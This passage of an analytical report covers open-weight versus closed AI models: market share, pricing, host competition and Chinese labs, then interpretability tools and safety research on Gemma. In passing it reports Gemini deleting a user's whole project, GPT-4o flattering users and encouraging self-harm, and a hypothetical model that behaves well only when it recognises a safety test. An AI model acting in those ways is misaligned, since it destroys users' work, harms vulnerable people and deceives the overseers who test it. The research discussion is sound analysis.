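The Vercel rows come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Menlo also gives average prices of $0.13 per million open tokens and $0.70 per million closed ones. The open price is 19% of the closed price, so Menlo's figures agree well with each other.

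On OpenRouter, open tokens cost more than a tenth as much as closed ones. Walker gives an average price of $0.14 per million tokens across all models, which works out to about $0.06 for open tokens and $0.26 for closed ones. At that ratio, open models with a 69% share of tokens would account for about 34% of spending. Vercel's ratio rose in July because customers started using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. These ratios don't compare models of equal ability, because developers tend to send easy, high-volume work to the cheapest open models.

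Token share and spending share measure dependence only indirectly. Suppose a firm sends 90% of its tokens to an open model to sort emails and 10% to Claude to write the software it sells. If the open model's host shut down, the firm could switch to another within a day or so. If it lost Claude, its main product might stop improving. Token share therefore makes the firm look more independent than it is. Spending share can mislead in the other direction. If a firm moves half its work from a closed model to an open one at a tenth of the price, the open model will account for only about 9% of its bill, even though it now does half the work.

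Still, the strongest labs have lost little, judging by spending. By Menlo's estimate, Anthropic's share of companies' spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Their combined share rose from 88% to 95%, so the market became more concentrated in the year open models grew fastest. Menlo's estimates should be treated with caution because it has a stake in Anthropic, but Vercel, which sells access to all the labs' models, puts Anthropic's share of spending through its gateway at 64% in August.

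Google seems to have lost the most to open models. On Vercel's gateway, its share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter. Developers had used Google's cheap models for a lot of consumer work, such as personal assistants, and much of that work moved to DeepSeek in July. Anthropic has stayed ahead in coding agents, where it received more than 80% of July's spending, although DeepSeek processed almost a third of the tokens.

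### Firms that moved

Revolut, a British financial company, says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The same article reports that the German software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products, including an internal assistant for consultants, with cheaper open ones, but it gives no savings figure for SAP.

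Revolut reported this figure itself, but it is believable, since a firm that used the same number of tokens at a tenth of the price would save exactly that much. Whether Revolut saved money overall also depends on its engineers' time. As an invented example, suppose the closed tools cost $500 per engineer a month, the open ones cost $50, and an engineer costs $10,000. The $450 saving disappears if the open model wastes 4.5% of the engineer's time, or about seven hours a month. The open model would waste no time if it were just as good at the firm's tasks, but it could easily waste seven hours if it were slightly worse at coding.

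Other firms will probably follow. Cybernews cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open models over the next year. But a firm can cut costs without switching providers. NDTV Profit, drawing on the Financial Times, names Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta among the companies that capped their staff's use of AI or steered them to cheaper models, which aren't necessarily open. On Vercel's gateway, 85% of the extra tokens OpenAI gained in July went to its cheapest GPT-5 model. When customers cut back on Claude Fable 5 in August, more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model.

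Using open models doesn't seem to reduce a firm's total AI bill either. The median business on Ramp's model-serving platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June. That was 21% more than in May and about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business spent. Most of these firms were heavy users adding open models to what they already bought.

### How open models help developers who never download them

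Few developers will run a trillion-parameter model themselves, but they may still gain from its release. There is good evidence that several hosts can compete to sell access to such a model, mixed evidence that open releases push closed labs to lower their prices, and little evidence that having an alternative helps developers bargain harder.

**Competition among hosts.** Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies serving models on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Walker found that the number of pairings of a model with a host rose from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342, and that about 77% of requests went to a model that more than one company served.

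List prices can make competition between hosts look weaker than it is. When Kimi K3 came out, most hosts charged the same list price as Moonshot, but list prices are misleading for agents. An agent sends the same long instructions and history again at every step, and a host can store a processed copy of this text, called a cache, and charge much less for the repeated part. Suppose one host charges $0.50 per million input tokens and finds half of them in its cache, while another charges $0.60 and finds 90%. If both charge a tenth of their list price for cached tokens, the first costs $0.275 per million and the second $0.114, despite its higher list price. Walker reports that for three popular open models, customers paid between 43% and 89% less than list prices would suggest, and the host with the lowest list price was often not the cheapest.

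More hosts also mean fewer interruptions. In a sample of 60 million OpenRouter requests from early October, 92.8% succeeded at the first host and 96.9% after OpenRouter automatically tried others. Switching hosts therefore prevented more than half of the failures. Closed models can have more than one seller too, as Claude does, but the lab decides who may sell them.

Competition among hosts is weaker than these counts suggest. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price for a model by 1%, developers' use of the model on that host rises by only slightly more than 1%. A host that cut its price by 10% would gain about 11% more usage and earn roughly what it did before, so it has little reason to cut. If developers treated hosts as interchangeable, a small price cut would increase usage far more. The estimate is based on day-to-day price changes, and customers may respond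 more strongly over several months.

In the first half of 2026, there was little sign that open releases were pushing down closed labs' prices. YipitData, which tracks OpenRouter and about $20 billion a year of companies' cloud spending, found that the price per token had fallen only 6% by the end of May. In June, closed labs' prices per token on Vercel's gateway rose by about 12%. The average price across the gateway fell by 13.6% in July, but it would have barely changed if customers hadn't switched to cheaper models. The average price of Anthropic's tokens went from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of other labs' tokens.

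Closed labs cut prices more visibly later in the summer. OpenAI discounted its mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna models from 27 July, eleven days after Kimi K3 launched. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, and that most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs. By November Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with the $5 and $25 that Tunguz lists for Opus 4.7.

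Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) compares closed models by the cost of a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, ignoring caches. Its November prices also include two open models.

| Model | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.20 |
| Amazon Ergo, on Bedrock | Open | $1.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 |
| Kimi K3, at its July price | Open | $6.00 |
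| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $8.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $16.00 |

Developers can no longer assume that an open model is cheaper than a closed one. Luna costs an eighth as much as Ergo, and K3 costs more than three of the five closed models, though these models differ in ability and in the number of tokens they need per task.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to open models, because closed labs also compete with each other. Walker finds that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter spending on the two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell from about 80% at the start of the year to about half by September, so OpenAI may have offered discounts to compete with Anthropic. Open models also put less pressure on the prices of the very best models. Vercel observes that price competition is happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it". A lower list price also does not always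 make a model cheaper to use. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic charged 75% less to store text in the cache for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, yet the newer model cost $3.69 per test task, up from $3.14, because its answers and reasoning cost more.

**Bargaining** is the hardest benefit to observe, because large customers negotiate their contracts in private. Suppose a closed model is worth $100,000 a month to a firm, before paying for it, and the firm's next-best option would leave it $40,000 better off after all costs. The firm will pay up to $60,000 for the closed model. If a new open model raises that $40,000 to $80,000, the firm will pay no more than $20,000. It may get a large discount without ever using the open model, provided the closed model's lab believes it would switch.

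Indirect evidence suggests that many firms could leave a provider. In the survey that The Decoder covers, 81% of large companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. Among Vercel customers who used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between the two months, but Vercel's service is designed for switching. Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025 about half of firms still used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others used one model for more than 90% of their work. Such firms would need to test another model before they could rely on it as an alternative.

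None of this shows that a lab gave a particular customer a better deal because of an open model. Small developers pay the list price, so they gain only if labs cut prices for everyone. A firm that needs a closed model nothing else matches has little bargaining power, because the lab knows the firm needs it. Vercel notes that customers who want something cheaper than Anthropic's cheapest model have to leave Anthropic, and that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending in July.

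### Dependence that remains or moves

#### Hosts, clouds and gateways

Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open models faster than they learn to run them, and the evidence so far supports this. According to 观察者网's account of Menlo's report, only 10% of AI developers further trained a model in 2026, up from 6%, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner. If the partner holds the adapted weights, the developer can leave without paying for the training again only if the contract lets it take the files.

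A gateway makes switching hosts easy but adds another company that can fail or raise its fees. The gateway OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases when Demirer and colleagues wrote. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). This dependence is mild, since developers can usually bypass the gateway and pay a host directly.

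#### Chips and Hugging Face

The shortage of chips is a more serious constraint. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying cloud graphics cards had sold out. Hosts that can already sell all their capacity have no need to undercut each other. A shortage can also interrupt service. During one shortage, according to Walker, the 15 worst-affected hosts completed as few as 18% of requests, although OpenRouter got 97.3% of its customers' requests through by trying other hosts.

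Moving to an open model may add a dependence. Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, so a developer who leaves Gemini for a Kimi model on rented Nvidia cards replaces Google with a host that in turn depends on Nvidia. Open models can also run on chips from Nvidia's rivals. theCUBE Research reports that AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new or adapted models in 2026, more than any other organisation, mostly to show what their hardware could do. It warns that a firm can become tied to the software and compressed formats that suit one maker's chips, even if the model's licence lets the firm run it anywhere.

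Nvidia also bought Hugging Face in September 2026, for nearly $13 billion. The site hosts more than three million models, and Gillin quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala's view that it is most companies' practical route to an open model. As the owner, Nvidia could give its own models more prominence or make versions for its chips easier to find. It would have much less power to cut developers off, because other sites can carry copies of any model whose licence allows it, and a firm that has stored the weights doesn't need the site. The purchase matters most to developers who download a model again each time they start a server, and they can protect themselves by keeping a copy.

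#### Tools that suit one model

A firm can easily connect to a different model, but what it has built around the old one may not work with the new one. Vercel says that changing models on its gateway takes one line of code, "so nothing locks a customer in", but instructions that work well with one model may fail with another, and the firm has to repeat its tests. Fine-tuning ties a firm more closely to a model, because the adjustments fit only that model. Hugging Face has more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, by theCUBE Research's count. Anyone who maintains one and wants to move to Kimi or Gemma must train again, though they can reuse their data.

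Developers seem to avoid depending on one provider when they can. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that customers were not loyal to any particular open lab, and that heavy users spread their work over more than 30 models on average. A firm with one or two engineers can hardly test that many.

#### The Chinese labs

According to Menlo's figures, Chinese models took 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi alone took 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Z.ai's GLM with 11% and Qwen with 3%. Llama, the most popular American open model, took 7%. Moonshot's share of spending on open models is larger than Anthropic's share of spending on all model APIs.

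Gateway figures show the same pattern but differ on its size. Walker estimates that about two-thirds of open tokens on OpenRouter ran on Chinese models in late September, which would be roughly 40% of all tokens. UA.News cites a tracker that puts Chinese labs' share at 73% to 75% of tokens between late November and early December. Their share may have risen that quickly, or the tracker may classify models differently.

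Relying on Moonshot for a model's weights is less risky than relying on Anthropic for Claude, since Moonshot can't withdraw weights it has published. American companies served 44% of the Chinese-model tokens on OpenRouter, so developers can use these models without sending data to China. Developers can also switch to whichever open lab is ahead, and the lead changes often. Tunguz describes DeepSeek losing its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi before newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself divided the market again.

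But a developer can't avoid a ban on all Chinese models by switching from one Chinese lab to another. Reuters' *Nvidia unveils open-source AI models* reported in December 2025 that many US states and government bodies had banned Chinese models over security concerns. Using an American host satisfies a customer who worries about where the data goes, but not one who bans the model itself. A firm that sells to customers with such bans loses access to Chinese models, which receive nearly nine-tenths of its competitors' spending on open models.

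### What a larger open Google model would add

Firms that can't use Chinese models had more choice in December 2026 than a year earlier. Amazon's Ergo, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Mistral's Large 4 had all come out since October, and older or smaller models were available from OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. A larger Gemma would have been more useful to these firms in the summer, before those three models came out.

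A Google model of about 120 billion parameters could still fill a gap in size. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it would fit on one 80 GB card. At the same compression, Ergo's weights take up 550 GB and Muse Spark Open's 408 GB, so they need at least seven and six cards respectively, before any working memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b already fits on one card, but it dates from August 2025. A firm with a single server and a ban on Chinese models would have a newer option if Google's model were as good for its size as the 31-billion-parameter Gemma was in April.

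The licence could matter just as much. Ergo's licence limits resale, which rules out many of the hosts that might otherwise compete with Amazon to serve the model. If Google used Apache 2.0 again, any host could sell the new model. Developers who can't use Chinese models would then get some of the competition on price and reliability that Kimi's and DeepSeek's users already have.

A 120-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't match the best open models, though. On Raschka's fixed index, Ergo trailed closed models by about 12 weeks more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did in early December. If Ergo is the strongest open model a firm may use, the ban on Chinese models sets the firm back by roughly those 12 weeks. To close that gap, Google would have to release an open model much closer to its current Gemini models.

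## What do open weights let safety researchers do?

Most developers need a model that does a job reliably, but safety researchers also want to know why it behaves as it does and what it might do in untested situations. An API lets them see the model's input and output text, while the weights also let them study the computation in between.

### What an API hides

As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A closed model's API normally doesn't return these, but someone with the weights can record them at every layer. They can also change the activations, which is a better way to find out what causes a behaviour. For example, if a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a model refuses a request, the pattern might cause the refusal or merely accompany it. A researcher can remove the pattern and see whether the model still refuses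 the same request.

Open weights also let researchers work from different points in a model's training. Labs often publish a base model, which has been through only the first and most expensive stage of training, alongside the chat version they made from it. If the chat version does something the base model doesn't, the later training probably introduced it. Researchers can also continue training the base model in a different way. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, they can even change the original training data, which weights alone don't allow.

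*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) analysed 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed a model's weights and 137 papers that used closed models, and found eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly required the weights because APIs offered only limited versions. The eighth was prompting, or sending inputs and studying the outputs, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. Miller and colleagues chose the papers to compare kinds of use, so the two totals don't show that open models are more popular. APIs may also have become more flexible since 2024.

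Prompting can still uncover serious problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. But once a provider retires a closed model, outsiders can't study it further or, as Miller and colleagues point out, replicate earlier findings about it.

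### Gemma Scope

Besides publishing Gemma's weights, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of tools that outside researchers can use to examine Gemma 2's activations. The tools are for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers.

A single activation is a list of many numbers, and one number on its own seldom means anything. There is some evidence that each list is a sum of a few meaningful patterns, but researchers don't know in advance what the patterns are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it with two equations:

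f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

Here x is the original activation. The first equation turns it into a much longer list, f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero. Each non-zero entry gives the strength of one learned pattern, called a latent. The second equation adds up the active patterns to produce x̂, an approximation of the original. The W and b terms are numbers the autoencoder learns in training.

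The function σ keeps the list mostly empty by setting an entry to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an entry of 0.7 stays at 0.7 and an entry of 0.3 becomes zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the approximation, and the second is the number of active latents multiplied by a penalty, λ. If λ is 0.01, activating one more latent is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.01. A higher penalty makes the description of the activation simpler but less accurate.

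A researcher then looks at which texts activate a latent and guesses what it represents. One latent in Gemma 3 seems to respond to online scams and fraudulent emails. The researcher can test such a guess by turning the latent up or down. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Gemma normally answers a question by saying it has no feelings or preferences, but with a group of "pirate" latents switched on, it replies that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure.

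Google published a second, larger set of tools for Gemma 3 in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, in 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3, in 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers with autoencoders | All in the 2B and 9B; three of 46 in the 27B | All, in every size |
| Tools for chat versions | Three layers of the 9B | Every size |
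| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B | Every layer of every size |
| Activations stored for training | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. This helps researchers trace how a latent in one layer leads to another several layers later. Gemma Scope 2 also has tools that cover several layers at once, because a model may spread one concept across them. Its tools for chat versions let researchers study behaviour that base models don't have, such as refusing requests.

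Few university groups could have made these tools themselves, because the first release took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its largest model of 2020. Lieberum and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on modern models used proprietary ones, which made it hard for other researchers to build on. Google published both the model and the tools, so other researchers can build on this work without making the tools themselves.

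Google DeepMind credits the first release with supporting research into why models make things up, how to identify secrets a model knows, and how to train safer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and a similar set of tools for Llama 3.1, to compare autoencoders with units the models already contain. If its title is right, researchers could get much of the benefit without training autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues called the technique immature and noted that researchers hadn't agreed on how to measure an autoencoder's quality.

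Researchers who use ready-made tools depend on what others choose to publish. *Transformer Key-Value Memories*, for instance, found no public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B. When a model's weights are public, others can build the missing tools, which nobody outside Google could do for Gemini. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page offered tools for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. By May, Decode Research had produced autoencoders for a small Gemma 4 model, which are listed on Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals.

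### Why Gemma produced distressed language

Open weights also let researchers at one lab investigate another lab's model. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Anthropic, studies why Google's models sometimes produce text that resembles emotional distress. Users had reported that Gemini deleted a whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. The paper measures the language a model produces and does not claim that the model feels anything.

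Researchers gave nine open and closed models tasks and rejected every answer, for up to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary questions. The researchers collected 4,000 responses from each model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration, and when GPT-5-mini rescored a sample of 260, 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

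More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher, the level at which the language becomes strongly negative. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

Anyone with API access could have run those tests on a closed model, but the next step needed base models. Soligo and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Ai2's OLMo. A base model hasn't learned to hold a conversation, so they gave each model the beginning of a response and had it write the rest. The openings were paraphrases of Gemma's responses, and each model continued every opening 50 times.

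When the opening was neutral, the base version of Gemma produced strongly negative language in 2% of continuations and the chat version in 6%. The chat versions of Qwen and OLMo produced none. When the opening for an ordinary question already included the first emotional words, the base models continued with strongly negative language 5% of the time for Qwen, 8% for Gemma and 14% for OLMo. Gemma's base model was therefore not unusual. Its later training strengthened the tendency, while the other labs' training weakened it.

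To correct the problem, Soligo and colleagues then collected 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. High-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests, with no loss on the mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. They also examined the model's activations and found that the training had reduced internal signs of negative emotion as well as frustrated language. They still think labs should prevent the problem during the original training, because suppressing the language in a more capable model might leave an underlying cause in place.

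Google has since retired Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the closed models in the study, so anyone who repeats the test through the same API will get answers from a newer model. But researchers who have the weights of Gemma 3 27B should be able to repeat that model's part of the experiment almost exactly by using the same settings.

### Which models researchers use

Open models are now common in scientific research. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21.3 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Software then removed false matches (such as "solar" when it didn't refer to the SOLAR model), passing mentions, and papers that used a chatbot only for writing help or similar tasks. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

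Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from those that use several. Researchers who use one family have usually chosen one model as a tool, while papers that use several are more likely to be research on AI itself. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026.

| Family | Share of papers using one family | Share of papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
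| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

The 44% is approximate. The software that classified papers by whether they used a model or only mentioned it was right about 89% of the time. Among single-family papers for which Dunivin could find an author's country, the open share in 2026 was only 35.8%, partly because the country was missing more often for papers that used open models.

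The figure covers all fields of science, so it doesn't measure how many safety researchers use open models. It also doesn't show how many researchers needed the weights. A sociologist who sorts survey answers with Qwen through a paid host counts the same as someone who examines Qwen's activations. Safety research probably falls more often into the second group, where nearly nine papers in ten used at least one open model, usually alongside closed ones.

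Most of the recent growth came from Chinese models, especially Qwen. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China. For other open models, the shares were 15.0% and 18.5%. A stronger preference for openness at Chinese institutions can't alone explain this pattern, because their researchers would then have used more Western open models too. Dunivin concludes that scientists choose models for a mix of ability, price, language and local support, and that many of the models they like happen to be open.

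Like companies, researchers therefore still depend on AI labs, but now on more of them. Gemma accounts for little of that dependence. In papers that used a single model family, researchers chose Gemini more than three times as often as Gemma, even though they couldn't inspect Gemini. Gemma may matter more in interpretability, where Google's tools give it an advantage, but Dunivin's data can't confirm this.

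### Do the findings apply to closed models?

The main objection to safety research on open models is that most of the models are small or old. Miller and colleagues found that most of the open models in their sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Some behaviour may appear only in more capable models. For example, a model that can recognise a safety test might behave well only during the test. A model too weak to recognise the test can't do this, so studying it would give false reassurance. Google DeepMind accepts part of the objection, since it covered the 27B version of Gemma 3 to study behaviour that appears only in larger models.

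Rival labs' releases have weakened the objection that open models are too small or too old for safety findings about them to matter. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Kimi K3 is far larger than any Gemma and came out close behind the best closed models.

Large models are expensive to study. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of storage to train autoencoders at one location in one layer. With three locations in each of 42 layers, that comes to about 12,600 tebibytes. A model with twice as many layers and activations twice as long would need four times as much. Researchers can store less by studying only a few layers, but they still have to run the model. At the $64 an hour that Hyperstack paid for its K3 cluster, 200 hours of experiments would cost $12,800.

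Training also differs from lab to lab, so even a large open model may be a poor guide to a closed one. Soligo and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison, because they gave open and closed models the same tests. Someone who had studied only Qwen and OLMo would have wrongly expected Gemini to stay calm. Studying Gemma would have correctly led them to expect distressed language from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but also to overestimate its severity, since Gemini Flash criticised itself harshly while Gemma sometimes broke down into incoherent text.

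The lab that trained a model predicted this behaviour better than whether its weights were public. That makes sense if Google trains Gemma and Gemini in similar ways. But the comparison covers only one behaviour in nine models, and it doesn't show that the behaviour has the same cause in both families. Soligo and colleagues traced Gemma's problem to its later training by examining the base model, which they couldn't do for Gemini.

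Methods probably transfer between models better than findings do. McDougall and colleagues took a technique that Anthropic had developed for tracing calculations across layers and used it on two small Gemma models. A researcher could also develop a method on Gemma or Qwen that someone at Google could try on Gemini. The latents wouldn't transfer, because an autoencoder trained on Gemma describes only Gemma's activations. Google would have to train new autoencoders on Gemini.

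### Studying a closed model without publishing it

A lab's own staff can examine its closed models as thoroughly as outsiders can examine open ones. OpenAI's staff, for example, could test the version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. Internal researchers can also study a model before release and persuade colleagues to change it. But their employer decides what they may publish, and it has a commercial interest in the results. Open models let outsiders compare a lab's claims with what the model does, which Tse and colleagues count as a benefit.

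Labs can also admit outside evaluators, as American labs may do under the government's voluntary testing scheme. These evaluators can warn about a dangerous model while the lab can still hold it back, whereas the public first sees an open model's weights after the decision to release them. Such programmes are better suited to testing what a model can do than to research that takes months and changes direction as results come in. Researchers whom the lab or government doesn't select get no access through them.

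A third option is for labs to keep the weights on their own servers but give researchers deeper access to the model. A researcher could ask for the activations in layer 20 during a thousand conversations, or ask the lab's system to remove one pattern and run the conversations again. Miller and colleagues think labs could in theory offer much more of this kind of access, but that intellectual property, competition and revenue give them reasons not to. Someone who collected enough activations could probably imitate the model better than someone who had only its answers. A lab could reduce that risk by limiting how many activations it returns or by returning only averages, though each restriction would rule out some experiments.

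The table compares these routes for someone outside Google.

| Route | Can they study Gemini itself? | Can they see and change activations? | Can they repeat the work after retirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator programme | If admitted | Only if Google allows it | Only if Google keeps the model available |
| Deeper access on Google's servers | If admitted | Within set limits | Only if Google keeps the model available |
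| Gemma's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rival's open weights | No | Yes | Yes |

Casper and colleagues list staged release, in which a lab gives partial access before publishing the weights, as a technical problem that still needs work. They are considering models that will eventually be open, but a system built for staged release could also give researchers lasting access to a model whose weights stay closed.

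### What rival models can't replace

Much safety research needs a capable model, but not Gemini specifically. Someone studying how fine-tuning removes refusals, or testing a new way to detect deception, can use Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open. A method that works on several labs' models is also more convincing than one that works only on Google's. Because rivals have released their weights, it matters fairly little for this kind of work that Gemini's are closed. A smaller Gemma model may still be the better choice for a researcher who has little money or wants to use Gemma Scope.

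Researchers can't answer questions about Gemini itself by studying rival models. These questions matter because many people use Gemini, so a fault in it could have wide effects. Outsiders can detect many faults by prompting, as Soligo and colleagues did with Gemini's distressed language. Without access to the model's internals and earlier stages of training, they have much more trouble finding the cause of a fault or checking that Google has fixed it.

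For some of these questions, Gemma is a better substitute for Gemini than a rival's model is, because Google makes it with research and technology from Gemini. The distress study supports using Gemma this way, but its evidence covers only one behaviour. The study also doesn't show whether Google's later training caused the problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash too, or whether 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses would be enough to correct it there. Outsiders could answer both questions if they had the weights of that model and its base model. The answers might not apply to Gemini 4, which Google may have trained differently.
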